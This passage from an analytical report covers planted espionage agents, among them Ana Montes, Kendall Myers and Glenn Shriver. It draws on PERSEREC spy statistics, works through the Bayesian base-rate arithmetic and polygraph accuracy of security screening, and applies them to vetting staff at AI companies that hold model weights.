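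Strict screening does not always deter planted applicants. The CIA's was among the strictest in the government, yet Shriver applied there, and Chinese officers paid him to do it. He had never worked in intelligence and may have had little idea how strict the screening was. The officers should have known, but they risked only $70,000 and an agent who knew none of their important secrets. A service that thinks it has little to lose may send an applicant even when it expects the attempt to fail.

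### What colleagues noticed

In April 1996 a DIA employee reported Montes to the agency's security office. That February, Cuban fighter jets had shot down two small planes flown by Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group based in Florida. The day before, Montes had arranged for a group of retired American officers, just back from Havana, to talk to government officials. The day after, a representative of the organisation that had sent them told the press that the United States shared the blame. The employee suspected that Cuba had arranged these events to influence American opinion and that Montes had helped. He knew that she opposed American policy on Cuba. He had also heard that on the Sunday after the attack she took a phone call at the Pentagon, became agitated and went home early.

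A DIA agent interviewed her in November, seven months later. Montes at first thought the interview was part of her routine reinvestigation, and she relaxed when she realised it was about the planes. She answered every question satisfactorily. Other officials confirmed her account of the February meeting, and the agent could not substantiate the allegation.

The inquiry tested the colleague's theory, which was weak on the available evidence because arranging a meeting was part of her job and the account of the phone call was second-hand. But he was right in his broader suspicion that she was working for Cuba, and clearing her of a part in one plot was little evidence against it. The second reinvestigation, under way at the same time, ended in March 1997 with no security concerns noted. In May the DIA admitted her to another secret programme, belonging to the agency that runs American spy satellites.

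He was the only DIA employee on record as raising a concern that year. Many others knew her views on Cuba and Nicaragua, but none seems to have thought them extreme enough to worry about. Her superiors admired her work, promoted her quickly and nominated her for awards. In the 1990s the head of American intelligence gave her a certificate of distinction. Good appraisals are not evidence of loyalty, because a planted agent has a strong reason to work hard for better access.

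Montes also gave her colleagues little to notice. Guards searched bags at random, and the DIA warned staff that it might monitor their computers, so she memorised what she read instead of taking documents home. She also kept to subjects she could justify as part of her job. The DIA's precautions did not stop her spying, but they seem to have limited what she passed on. They would hamper a thief of model weights far more, since nobody can memorise a file that size.

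### The leads that exposed Montes and Myers

By April 1998 American investigators knew that Cuba had an agent inside the intelligence agencies, but not who it was. At first they believed the person worked for the CIA. One clue was a trip to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, but the air force routinely destroyed its travel records after six months, and the search for them failed. The FBI was checking its possible leads one by one and had not yet reached the Department of Defense.

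In September 2000, DIA counterintelligence agents began to focus on Montes and tried to interest the FBI through people they knew in its Washington office. On 13 October they met FBI agents and presented evidence that she fitted the description. The Inspector General concluded that the DIA's lack of a written procedure may have delayed this. A formal referral to FBI headquarters, which the law provided for, might have got a quicker response.

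The investigation then took almost a year, partly because the FBI needed a court's permission for surveillance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Montes was about to get work connected with the coming war in Afghanistan. The FBI would have liked more time to see whether she led them to other spies, but the DIA's director would not wait. Agents arrested her at her office on 21 September. She pleaded guilty the following March, and a judge sentenced her to 25 years.

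The original source remains officially secret. During the final interview, FBI agents told Montes that a senior Cuban intelligence official had given them information implicating her. That may be true, or they may have said it to get her to talk. The inspectors were harsh about the years before October 2000. One defence official told them that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky." The inspectors found at least 11 cases in which managers' indifference hindered the sharing of counterintelligence information, and concluded that reluctance to share had let Montes go on spying for several years.

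Myers escaped detection for longer. The FBI arrested him in 2009, 24 years after the State Department cleared him and after he had retired. He had talked about his work for Cuba to someone working undercover for the FBI who posed as a Cuban officer. As with Montes, counterintelligence officers exposed him by looking for a spy.

### What is public about how the CIA found Shriver

Shriver is the only one of the three who failed to get in. His case would be good evidence for entry vetting if the vetting caught him, but officials have given conflicting accounts of whether it did.

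Three days after his guilty plea, The Washington Times (2010) reported that screening by security and counterintelligence officials had uncovered his ties to China. An unnamed official said the CIA's thorough background investigations had led to his discovery early in the hiring process. A CIA spokeswoman called the case a counterintelligence success but would not say how the agency had found him. The following month, China Brief gave a slightly different account, in which investigators confronted him in spring 2010 about inconsistencies in his statements and probably got a confession.

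In 2012 an official told Washingtonian that the CIA had not learned of Shriver's connection to Chinese intelligence through its normal background investigation. In this account, the agency already knew about him when it invited him to a final round of interviews in June 2010, and the interviews were a sham. The magazine inferred from the secrecy around the tip that it came from intercepted messages, a source in China or a defector. The FBI arrested Shriver at Detroit airport on 22 June, a week after his last interview.

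A 2017 Newsweek article, *China Checkers*, gives a third version. CIA investigators grew suspicious as they looked into his time in China. He then became so nervous during a polygraph that he withdrew his application and nearly ran from the room, months before his arrest. This is hard to reconcile with the 2012 magazine account, in which he was still being interviewed a week before the FBI arrested him.

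The court papers establish what Shriver did and the lies he told, but not whether routine screening or a tip exposed him. When he pleaded guilty, the Department of Justice's *Michigan Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Spy* said only that agents, analysts and prosecutors had "detected and neutralized" his scheme. Officials had a reason to credit screening either way, since doing so made the CIA look careful and would have protected any secret source. The 2012 account is more specific, but its denial rests on one unnamed official. The accounts could also be partly compatible, if a tip led the CIA to look at Shriver and the screening then recorded his lies.

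The CIA's slowness helped, whichever version is right. Shriver applied in June 2007, and the agency did not call him in for final processing until December 2009. He had no access during those two and a half years, and by keeping in touch with his Chinese intelligence officers he gave investigators more chances to find him. Montes had started work less than four months after applying.

### Would stricter entry vetting have stopped Montes?

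The DIA could have been stricter in 1985 in several ways, and some would have worked better than others.

Finishing the background investigation before hiring her would probably have helped most, because the DIA would have discovered the false degree while she was still an applicant. The head of its polygraph branch, arguing for testing applicants, told the inspectors that it is far easier not to hire someone with security problems than to fire them. The same reasoning applies to background investigations. But rejecting her for the lie would not have revealed that she was a spy, and the agency might have hired her anyway. Its officials knew about the lie in 1986, when they could still have dismissed her without much trouble, and they let her stay.

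A polygraph in 1985 might have caught or deterred Montes. She was new to espionage, only months back from her first secret trip to Cuba, so passing a polygraph later does not prove that she would have passed in 1985. But it does make it hard to claim that the test would have stopped her. Stricter questions about her politics would have done more harm than good, since they would have excluded much of her graduate school and taught a real spy to keep quiet. Montes said that her 1986 interview had taught her to do this.

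If the DIA had rejected her, Cuba would still have had an agent with a clearance who was looking for work. She had applied to three other federal organisations. The Naval Investigative Service turned her down, the arms control agency never replied, and a research division of the Library of Congress offered her a job after she had already committed to the DIA. The inspectors doubted that Cuba could have found a more valuable place for her than the DIA, so rejecting her would probably have reduced the damage a good deal, though it would not have prompted anyone to look for her elsewhere.

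Only two of the Inspector General's 11 findings were mainly about hiring. One was that the DIA still did not polygraph applicants in 2005, four years after her arrest. The other was that it had no coordinated way to judge applicants' suitability. The CIA and the NSA brought security, personnel and psychological specialists together to consider difficult cases, and the inspectors recommended that the DIA do the same. The DIA's director agreed in principle to this and to polygraphing applicants. A joint panel addresses the failure of 1986 more directly than a polygraph does, because investigators had already found the lie but nobody at the DIA had the job of deciding what it meant.

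## How often American spies were recruited before access

Montes and Myers show that planted agents can pass American vetting and spy for many years, but two cases cannot show how common such agents are. The best public evidence comes from the Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which keeps a database of Americans who spied or tried to, and has published four reports on it. Most of the people in the database volunteered. The latest report covers 209 people, of whom only eight can be identified as planted agents from published details, though the true number is probably higher.

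### Who is in the database

The second report, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), covers 150 people. The fourth, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209. The researchers worked mainly from newspapers, biographies and collections of case histories. Several coders used the same codebook to record each person's job, clearance, motives and first contact with a foreign service.

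The database includes people without an espionage conviction if they pleaded guilty to a lesser offense, or if there was clear evidence against them but they fled, died or received immunity. It includes unregistered foreign agents if there is evidence that they collected information for a government. The 2017 report also counts some leaks to the press, illegal exports and thefts of trade secrets. Everyone in the database is an American citizen, so it cannot show how often intelligence services plant foreign nationals.

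Herbig divides the 209 by when they began spying. The percentages below leave out two people whose route into spying is unknown.

| Began spying | People | Volunteered | Recruited by a foreign service | Recruited by a friend or relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 34 (51%) | 26 | 7 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 47 (64%) | 15 | 12 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 39 (59%) | 16 | 11 |

Over the whole period, 120 people (58 per cent) volunteered and foreign services recruited 57 (28 per cent). Volunteers peaked in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and investigators stopped 39 per cent of all would-be spies before they passed anything. Seven people in the last period gave information to the American public rather than to a foreign power, but leaving them out lowers the volunteers' share only from 59 to 56 per cent.

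It is not always clear whether a spy volunteered or was recruited. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor in Hawaii, gave secrets to a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student who had become his lover and asked for help with her research. The press called this a honey trap, but the database lists him as a volunteer. It lists Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submariner, as a recruit, although it was the FBI, posing as a Russian, that had written to him.

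### Two figures that do not count planted agents

Many of the 57 people recruited by foreign services already had access, so not all of them were planted agents. In 1958 a Soviet agent who knew that Nelson Drummond, a US Navy clerk, was in debt stopped him on a London street and offered him £250. Drummond spied for five years. In the 2002 data, people recruited by a service began spying at a median age of 38, compared with 30 for volunteers. Most of the American recruits were therefore probably well into their careers, unlike the Cambridge and East German students, who were in their twenties.

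Some planted agents may also be missing from the 57. Marta Velazquez, a fellow student already working for Cuba, recruited Montes, so a coder could reasonably count Montes as recruited by a friend.

The other misleading figure is the share of spies without a security clearance. Of the 66 people since 1990 whose status is known, 29, or 44 per cent, had no clearance when they began. This sounds like a large group of people who turned to spying first and looked for access later. But Herbig's list shows how each of them got information:

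- Sixteen passed material that was not classified, though some of it was subject to export controls. John Roth, a retired physics professor, had let two foreign graduate students work on restricted drone research.
- Six had once held a clearance and relied on memory or on documents they had kept.
- Five depended on an accomplice who had access or used to have it.
- One stole classified information, and one only claimed to be able to get it.

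Shriver is among the 16 because he had no secrets to pass. The full list goes back to the 1940s but omits Velazquez and Kendall Myers, both of whom Cuban intelligence recruited before they got the government posts it wanted them to have. The list therefore can't serve as a count of planted agents.

### Eight planted agents

A better count has to go through the individual cases. The table includes anyone who agreed to work for a foreign service before having the access it wanted and then tried, successfully or not, to get a post or clearance that would provide that access. The evidence comes from the two PERSEREC reports and, for Montes and Shriver, the investigations described earlier.

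| Person | Worked for | Began | Attempt to get access | Arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Koecher | Czechoslovakia | by 1973 | Worked inside the CIA | 1984 |
| James Clark | East Germany | 1976 | Got a contractor's clearance in 1986, later an Army job | 1997 |
| Kendall Myers | Cuba | 1978 | Got a State Department clearance in 1985 | 2009 |
| Theresa Squillacote | East Germany | 1980 | Government lawyer who got a clearance while spying | 1997 |
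| Marta Velazquez | Cuba | 1983 | Government lawyer from 1989 | Never; moved to Sweden in 2002 |
| Ana Montes | Cuba | 1984 | Joined the DIA in 1985 | 2001 |
| John Yai | North Korea | 1997 | Planned to get a government job but never did | 2003 |
| Glenn Shriver | China | 2004 | Applied to the State Department and CIA | 2010 |

The eight are about 4 per cent of the 209, and six of them got access. Koecher is the least certain case, because Herbig and Wiskoff say only that he was a CIA mole whose spying was a professional duty to his homeland. Yai, a Los Angeles businessman, sent North Korea publicly available information and tried to place young Koreans in jobs with access to secrets, so he was a recruiter as well as a would-be planted agent.

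The count excludes several similar cases. Glenn Souther volunteered to spy for the Soviets and later obtained a clearance. Edward Buchanan admitted that he joined the Air Force planning to sell secrets, but no intelligence service had recruited him. The FBI believed that the engineer Chi Mak had worked under Chinese direction since the 1960s, but PERSEREC dates his spying from 1983.

The count is a minimum, because PERSEREC's list doesn't give the date each person first had access. If every recruit on the list had been a planted agent, the number would be 87, including those recruited by friends and relatives. The recruits' ages suggest that the true number is much closer to eight. Some of the dates the list does give are also unreliable. It lists Montes as spying from 1980, more than four years before the dinner at which she agreed to help Cuba.

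Some of the eight cases were linked. Clark and Squillacote belonged to the same East German ring, and Velazquez recruited Montes. Three of the six who got access worked for Cuba, and 12 of the 13 people on the list who worked for Cuba had been recruited. An organisation that a service like Cuba's wants to penetrate should therefore expect more planted agents than the overall 4 per cent suggests.

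### Do the known cases undercount them?

Planted agents may be scarce in the database because they are harder to catch. A volunteer has to find a buyer, and many do so by phoning or visiting an embassy that the FBI is watching. A planted agent makes contact with the foreign service before the employer has any reason to look. In the 2002 data, investigators stopped 39 people before they passed anything. Of these, 36 were volunteers and only one had been recruited by a foreign service, out of 32 such recruits overall.

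There is also some evidence that recruits spy for longer than volunteers. Of the 32 people recruited by an intelligence service, 13 spied for at least five years, compared with 13 of the 94 volunteers. Part of the gap exists because investigators stopped many volunteers immediately. Among people who did pass information, 42 per cent of recruits and 22 per cent of volunteers spied for at least five years. But most of those recruits probably already had access, so the comparison is only indirect evidence for the claim about planted agents.

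The six planted agents who got access lasted between 11 and 31 years from when they started until they were arrested or, in Velazquez's case, left. Those figures include the wait for access and, for Clark and Squillacote, seven years after East Germany ceased to exist. Long careers also attract more attention from journalists and investigators, which makes it easier to establish that someone was a planted agent.

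The evidence on damage is weaker. Herbig and Wiskoff named 14 of the most "successful" spies, judged by how long they had spied and how much harm the public thought they had done. The 2017 list classes nine of them as volunteers, including Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Walker. None of the three planted agents then in the database was among the 14. Montes had only just been arrested and was not part of the analysis, though a later one might well have included her.

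Herbig reports that the share of people who spied for five years or more fell from 37 per cent in the first period to 26 per cent in the 1980s and 18 per cent since 1990. This seems to suggest that hidden long-term spies have become less common, and she calls the trend heartening. But part of the fall is a result of the method, because the database could not include someone who began in 2005 and was still undiscovered in 2015. Velazquez began in 1983, and her case did not become public until 2013. The most recent figure may rise as more such cases come to light.

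Government policy also affected which spies became known. From 1954 to 1976, a secret agreement let the CIA decide whether to refer its employees to the Justice Department for suspected crimes, including espionage. Officials often preferred to remove a spy quietly rather than discuss secrets in court. Prosecutions became common only from the late 1970s, because of a change of policy and new laws on surveillance and secret evidence. The known cases from before then therefore probably include too few people from intelligence agencies, which are obvious places for a foreign service to plant someone.

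Entry vetting may have stopped other planted agents without anyone realising. If an agency rejected an applicant for debts or a false degree, and the applicant was also working for a foreign service, the case would appear in the database only if someone later discovered the connection, so the data can't show how many such people applied.

Planted agents would be the most common kind of spy only if the undercount were very large. If investigators exposed only one in five planted agents, the eight known cases would imply a total of 40, which is a third of the 120 known volunteers, and some volunteers escape detection too. The one-in-five rate is an assumption, since nobody knows the real rate.

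### Foreign ties and contractors

Naturalised citizens made up 17 per cent of the spies in the 2002 data, more than four times their share of the American population. Foreign services had recruited 12 of the 26 naturalised spies (46 per cent), compared with 17 per cent of those born in the United States. The difference was larger between spies with and without "foreign attachments", meaning relatives, friends or business contacts who were not American citizens. Services had recruited 27 of the 65 spies with such ties (42 per cent) and 5 of the 83 without them (6 per cent).

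These figures suggest whom a service is likely to approach, but not how likely a person with foreign relatives is to spy. Intelligence agencies need people who know other countries and languages, so the general population is a poor comparison. Millions of Americans have had access to secrets, and Herbig and Wiskoff say that 32 recruits are no reason to doubt the reliability of citizens with foreign connections. Foreign ties influenced the spying in at least a quarter of the 32 cases.

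The third PERSEREC report, Herbig (2008), *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, covered 173 people. According to Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, it found that spies since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens and to have divided loyalties, though 65 per cent were born in the United States. Among the planted agents, Shriver grew up in Michigan, and Myers was a great-grandson of Alexander Graham Bell. A check focused on foreign birth would have given little reason to stop either of them.

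Contractors made up 12 per cent of the spies in the first period, 11 per cent in the 1980s and 21 per cent since 1990. Herbig attributes the rise to the government's greater use of contractors after the attacks of September 2001. Because contractors held more of the clearances, one would expect their share of the spies to rise even if they were no more likely than civil servants to spy.

A contractor's own security can still be the weak point. Randy Jeffries was a messenger for a Washington company that transcribed secret testimony for Congress. He had no clearance, but in 1985, two months into the job, he took classified pages he was supposed to destroy and offered them to the Soviets. The company had lied to government auditors about how it protected such papers.

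### The case for watching people already cleared

Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that "very few people apply for access to classified information intending to commit espionage". They wanted to keep initial vetting, especially for young military recruits, but shift more of the effort to people who already had clearances. PERSEREC was then developing an automated system to check those people's records, an early form of continuous vetting.

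Their sentence would be true even if every spy had been a planted agent, because almost all applicants are honest. The right division of effort depends on how many spies had already agreed to spy when they applied. The 2002 analysis included only three of the eight planted agents, Koecher, Clark and Squillacote, because the other five came too late. Even with those five added, the known cases support the advice, since most spies volunteered and many of the recruits already had access.

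The reasons people gave for spying also often arose after they were hired. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 41 of the 150 went through a divorce, a death, a new love affair or a similar upheaval in the months before they began spying. In the 2017 data, 68 of the 209 reportedly had debt problems beforehand, and 44 showed unexplained wealth while spying. But most people with debts or failing marriages never spy, and the researchers had no comparable figures for honest employees.

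Later checks have a poor record too. Herbig and Wiskoff counted at least six people who were already spying when the government screened them. Clark had worked for East Germany for ten years when he lied about his communist past and got a clearance. Squillacote and Souther also got clearances while spying. Sergeant Clyde Conrad, who sold NATO war plans to Hungary, passed a reinvestigation in 1978 despite his unexplained wealth and his habit of working late alone in a vault. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations while living lavishly on Soviet and East German money.

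The sixth, the Army codebreaker David Boone, did lose his access. A reinvestigation in 1990 found his debts, and he resigned the following year. Nobody suspected him of spying until the FBI caught him in a sting in 1998. The reinvestigation limited the harm he could do but did not reveal that he was a spy, and it may be that such checks can usually do no more than that.

The prospect of a check can also push someone toward spying. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer working on stealth aircraft, was deep in debt after his marriage failed and expected a reinvestigation to cost him his clearance and his job. He tried to sell secrets to the Soviets to get out of trouble, and the FBI caught him. An employer that wants staff to admit such problems has to offer them some way to keep earning a living.

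Colleagues sometimes notice what a records check misses. Michael Allen, a Navy clerk in the Philippines, copied too many documents, spent freely and boasted about foreign agents. His co-workers reported him, and investigators filmed him stuffing classified papers into his clothes. But when two people walked in on Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant who spied for East Germany, while he was photographing secret documents, they apologised for disturbing him and left.

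## What screening can find when planted agents are rare

At least eight of the 209 Americans in the PERSEREC database were planted agents. But an employer screening applicants needs to know the base rate, which is the share of applicants who are planted agents. The base rate largely determines how likely it is that an applicant flagged by screening is a planted agent.

Spying of any kind is very rare among people with access to government secrets. Taylor and Snow (1997) studied 139 Americans charged with spying and estimated in *Cold War Spies* that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access ever commit treason. The true rate is probably higher, since some spies are never caught. Nobody knows the rate among applicants to AI companies. It could be much higher, because only a few companies hold the most valuable weights and a foreign intelligence service can concentrate on those companies.

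### A check on 400 applicants

In this invented example, 400 people apply for posts with access to model weights, and two of them are planted agents. The base rate is 0.5 per cent, about 500 times Taylor and Snow's figure. The company runs a check that flags 20 per cent of planted agents and 5 per cent of honest people. On average, the results look like this:

| | Planted agents | Honest applicants | Total |
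|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.4 | 19.9 | 20.3 |
| Passed | 1.6 | 378.1 | 379.7 |
| Total | 2 | 398 | 400 |

A true positive is a planted agent whom the check flags, a false positive is an honest person whom it flags, and a false negative is an agent who passes. The company flags about 20 people, each with about a 2 per cent chance of being a planted agent (0.4 divided by 20.3). It misses 1.6 agents on average, and in a given round of hiring it has a 64 per cent chance of missing both. If it rejects everyone it flags, it turns away about 50 honest people for every agent it stops.

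Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. To find the chance that a flagged person is planted, take the chance that an applicant is both planted and flagged, and divide it by the chance that an applicant is flagged at all. In symbols, A stands for a planted agent, H for an honest person and F for a flag, and the vertical bar means "given":

P(A | F) = P(F | A) × P(A) / [P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | H) × P(H)]

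With the invented numbers, that is (0.20 × 0.005) / (0.20 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995), or about 0.02.

The check is four times as likely to flag an agent as an honest person, so a flag roughly quadruples the chance that someone is an agent, from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 50. If only 1 applicant in 100,000 were an agent, the same flag would raise the chance only to about 1 in 25,000. Passing the check lowers an applicant's chance of being an agent only from 0.5 per cent to 0.42 per cent, so the company learns almost nothing about the people it clears.

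### Running the same check four times

If the company runs the check four times, and each run makes its errors independently of the others, an agent has a 20 per cent chance of being caught each time. The chance of passing all four runs is 0.8^4, or 41 per cent, so the company catches 59 per cent of planted agents. It also flags about 74 honest people at least once, or 18.5 per cent of them. A flagged person is slightly less likely to be an agent than after a single run, at 1.6 per cent, but the company catches nearly three times as many agents.

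Independence is a reasonable assumption when errors come from bad luck. One investigator may call a referee who is on holiday or overlook a page, and a second may not. But if an agent passes because the file contains nothing suspicious, every later investigator will read the same clean file and reach the same result. Four runs then catch the same 20 per cent of planted agents as one run. If the false alarms about honest people still vary from run to run, the extra runs only add honest people to those under suspicion, bringing their number to 74. A flagged person is then about as likely to be an agent as an applicant picked at random.

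A planted agent is closer to this second case. The intelligence service knows roughly what an employer looks at, and it has had years to choose someone suitable and keep the relationship out of any record. Montes's two reinvestigations missed her spying because it was not in the records and the colleagues whom investigators interviewed did not know about it.

The match is only approximate, because people's lives change. A check five years later may find new debts, travel or contacts, as the Army's did when it found David Boone's debts. A repeat check that covers new events is therefore worth more than a rereading of the original application.

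### What a tip adds

New evidence can help far more than rechecking the same file. Suppose a defector tells the authorities that the foreign service meets its recruits at a particular summer school. Both planted applicants attended it, and so did about eight of the honest ones, or 2 per cent. The company now has ten names, two of them agents. If the original check had also flagged one of the ten, for reasons unconnected with the summer school, that person would have about a 50 per cent chance of being an agent.

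These numbers are invented too, and they overstate the tip's reliability, since a real one may be vague, mistaken or deliberately deceptive. A company would also usually depend on a government to pass it on. But the tip is valuable because it comes from inside the foreign service, so it can expose an agent whose file is clean.

A tip can also make old information more useful. Kendall Myers told the State Department that he had spent two weeks in Cuba in 1978 for personal and academic reasons, according to 6abc's *Couple accused of spying for Cuba for 30 years*. Cuban intelligence recruited him the following year. Many honest scholars visit countries that interest them, so the trip alone was a poor reason to suspect him, but it mattered much more once investigators were looking for a Cuban agent in the department. Spyscape's *A Spycatcher’s Story*, which draws on an interview with the investigator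 Robert Booth, treats Myers's Cuban connection as critical. In Bayesian terms, the search had raised the base rate, because investigators were now comparing a limited group of possible spies.

### The polygraph and 10,000 employees

American law bars most private employers from using the polygraph, but research on it shows how the arithmetic works for a real test. In the early 2000s the Department of Energy used polygraphs to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The National Research Council, part of the American national academies that advise the government on science, assessed the scientific evidence for this kind of screening in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

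The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Examiners have to decide how strong a reaction counts as failing, so the council calculated the results for a strict setting, meant to catch most spies, and a lenient one, meant to avoid failing honest staff.

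| Result | Spies, strict | Others, strict | Spies, lenient | Others, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the strict setting, the agency has 1,606 people to investigate, of whom about one in 200 is a spy. At the lenient setting it has only 41, but eight of the ten spies pass. The lenient test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but an agency could get 99.9 per cent right by testing nobody and declaring everyone honest.

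The same test can look useful to the police because the base rate of guilt among their suspects is much higher. If half of a group of suspects are guilty, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.80 is set to catch half of the liars, about 81 per cent of the people who fail will be guilty. If the same test is used on employees of whom one in 1,000 is a spy, about 0.4 per cent of those who fail will be spies. The council found that the base rate affected the number of false alarms far more than the test's accuracy or setting did.

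Some agencies appeared to use lenient settings. The Department of Defense reported that 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, about 3 per cent, produced significant reactions or substantive information. The National Research Council calculated that a test that failed 3 per cent of people would catch 48 per cent of serious offenders if its index were 0.90, and 25 per cent if it were 0.80. After Robert Hanssen's arrest, the FBI tested about 700 of its staff, and its director said that fewer than 1 per cent had results the FBI could not resolve. At an index of 0.80, a test that failed 1 per cent of people would catch 13 per cent of spies. Three such tests over Hanssen's career would have had about a one in three chance of catching him if their errors were independent, and a lower chance if he passed each time for the same reason.

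### How accurate the polygraph really is

The council considered an index of 0.90 too optimistic for screening. It based its estimates on 57 studies of specific incidents, most of which used mock crimes. The median index in the laboratory data was 0.86. An examiner investigating a theft can ask about that theft, but someone screening employees has to ask general questions, such as whether they have ever given classified information to an unauthorised person. An honest employee who once mentioned something sensitive at dinner may react to that question, and may not even know which answer is true. The council found only one field study directly about screening applicants, and it was flawed. If the index were 0.80, catching eight of the ten spies would mean failing about 3,600 innocent employees.

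A tip is also useful because it can let investigators ask specific questions, such as about where a service trained its agents or whom they met. The council thought polygraph tests were likely to be more accurate when such questions were possible.

The other difficulty is what to do with people who fail. No test for spying is as decisive as the biopsy that lets doctors use an imperfect screening test for cancer. As the council understood the Department of Energy's process, further investigation almost always cleared the people who failed, unless they had confessed to something. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some officers were in effect suspended for years.

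A pass can also do harm, because it can make officials too trusting. The National Research Council found a widespread belief among security officials that passing clears someone of suspicion. In the council's example, passing the lenient test only lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250. Montes had passed her polygraph by 1994, and an official who took that as proof of her loyalty would have had less reason to take her colleague's warning seriously in 1996.

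The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It said that if agencies did use it, a failed test should lead to a detailed investigation, not directly to dismissal. It also looked for serious studies of combining the polygraph with other checks and found none, so there was no evidence on whether the polygraph's errors are independent of theirs in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* records that the department later reduced its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. Testing fewer people produces fewer total false alarms, but a failed test becomes more informative only if spies are more common in the smaller group, which is plausible when its members have the most sensitive access.

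Researchers still disagree about the polygraph's accuracy. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed the research published since the council's report and found that the quality of the research had changed little and that the report's conclusions still stood. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, pooled 138 sets of results and reached a more favourable view. They concluded that the test can be accurate and that laboratory findings carry over to real cases, though they acknowledged limits in the field research. One affiliation listed on their paper is Converus, which sells lie-detection technology.

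The outcome of this dispute matters less for screening than one might expect. Suppose the polygraph's supporters are right that it is 90 per cent accurate, for liars and truthful people alike. Among the council's 10,000 employees, it would catch nine of the ten spies, but 999 honest people would also fail, so more than 99 per cent of those who failed would be innocent.

Newer laboratory studies still do not show how well lie detection would work in the workplace. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, a professional examiner tested people about a mock theft, mixing details of the theft with similar but irrelevant ones. This method needs a known event with details that only the culprit would recognise, which an employer screening applicants does not have. Interviewers who trust their instincts are unlikely to do better. The review *Lie Detection*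 found that people can barely detect lies from nonverbal behaviour, although systematic analysis of what someone says works better.

### Does screening keep planted agents away?

Defenders of screening reply that much of its value is in deterring agents, who then never appear in the employer's count of those caught. An intelligence service that expects a thorough check may decide not to send anyone, or may discard recruits with debts, criminal records or obvious links to its own country.

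Suppose an intelligence service has ten recruits and can tell that a company's check would flag two of them. If it drops those two and sends the other eight, all eight pass, and the check has kept two agents away. If it instead replaces the two with recruits whose files are clean, all ten pass, and the check has only delayed the service. In both cases the company's records show no agents caught, so the company cannot tell from them whether the check kept anyone out.

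The National Research Council thought it likely that polygraph screening deters some people, but it was struck by how little scientific evidence there was on what produces the effect. It found only indirect support for the idea that people behave differently when they expect a test to catch them and fear the consequences. The effect depends on their belief in the test, so it could exist even if the test did not work, but a foreign service can also read the council's table.

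The cases of Montes and the four spies in the Inspector General's study suggest that a polygraph can influence where someone applies. But the sample is small and unusual, consisting only of people who spied anyway, and the CIA's strict screening did not deter Shriver from applying there.

Myers's career suggests that an agent rejected by one employer may try another. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Cuban intelligence directed him to seek work at the State Department or the CIA. He applied to the CIA in 1981 and did not get the job. The reasons are unclear, but screening may have kept him out. He went on to a career at the State Department, which gave Cuba an agent there. Spyscape describes the department as the only agency in the American intelligence community whose officials do not always take polygraphs.

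Evidence that services discard recruits with visible problems is even weaker. Soviet and East German officers had recruits hide their politics, so they clearly thought about what a check would find. But the number of candidates they rejected for visible problems is unknown, so nobody can say how much screening reduced the supply of agents.

The best evidence that screening can expose planted applicants involves criminal gangs. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began requiring polygraphs for all law enforcement applicants in 2012, after rapid hiring had led to more arrests of its agents. The Durango Herald reported that James Tomsheck, CBP's head of internal affairs from 2006 to 2014, said about 30 applicants admitted during the test that drug cartels had sent them. CBP summaries described by The Daily Beast record dozens of attempts to infiltrate the Border Patrol, including by ten applicants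 with suspected links to organised crime who had received training for the polygraph.

These applicants resembled planted agents in that an outside organisation had sent them to get a job. The polygraph exposed the 30 because they confessed, and the council found no evidence that people confess more readily during a real polygraph test than when attached to a dummy machine they believe is real. Someone whom an intelligence service has prepared for years may be less likely to confess than a cartel's recruit. The ten trained applicants show that an organisation may respond to a test by preparing people for it, although CBP evidently identified those ten.

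According to the Federation of American Scientists, CBP also argued that fewer than 1 per cent of applicants who passed the polygraph went on to fail the background investigation. This figure doesn't show whether the polygraph had already removed the unsuitable applicants or both checks missed the same ones, since either would produce a low failure rate.

Screening can also turn away honest applicants. According to the Observer-Reporter, so many people failed CBP's polygraph that the agency could not fill its jobs, and some members of Congress and union officials believed the agency was treating qualified applicants unfairly. A panel of law enforcement experts nevertheless called the test an important tool and recommended testing existing employees too. Whether the losses are worth it depends partly on how easily an employer can replace the people it turns away. The National Research Council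 observed that mistakenly rejecting a nuclear physicist probably does more harm than mistakenly rejecting a baggage screener. An AI company choosing among a few hundred specialists is more like the physicist's employer, though it also has more to lose if it hires an agent.

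## Government clearances and the private version drafted for AI labs

The best evidence against a planted agent usually comes from inside the service that recruited them, and governments collect it. An American security clearance, the government's decision that a person may see classified information, depends partly on a search of government files that may contain such evidence. The investigation also includes a long form, other records and interviews. In March 2026 a group of AI security specialists published a draft private version of this process for companies that hold model weights. A company can copy the form and the interviews, but it can't search the government's files or prosecute an applicant for lying.

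### A Top Secret clearance, step by step

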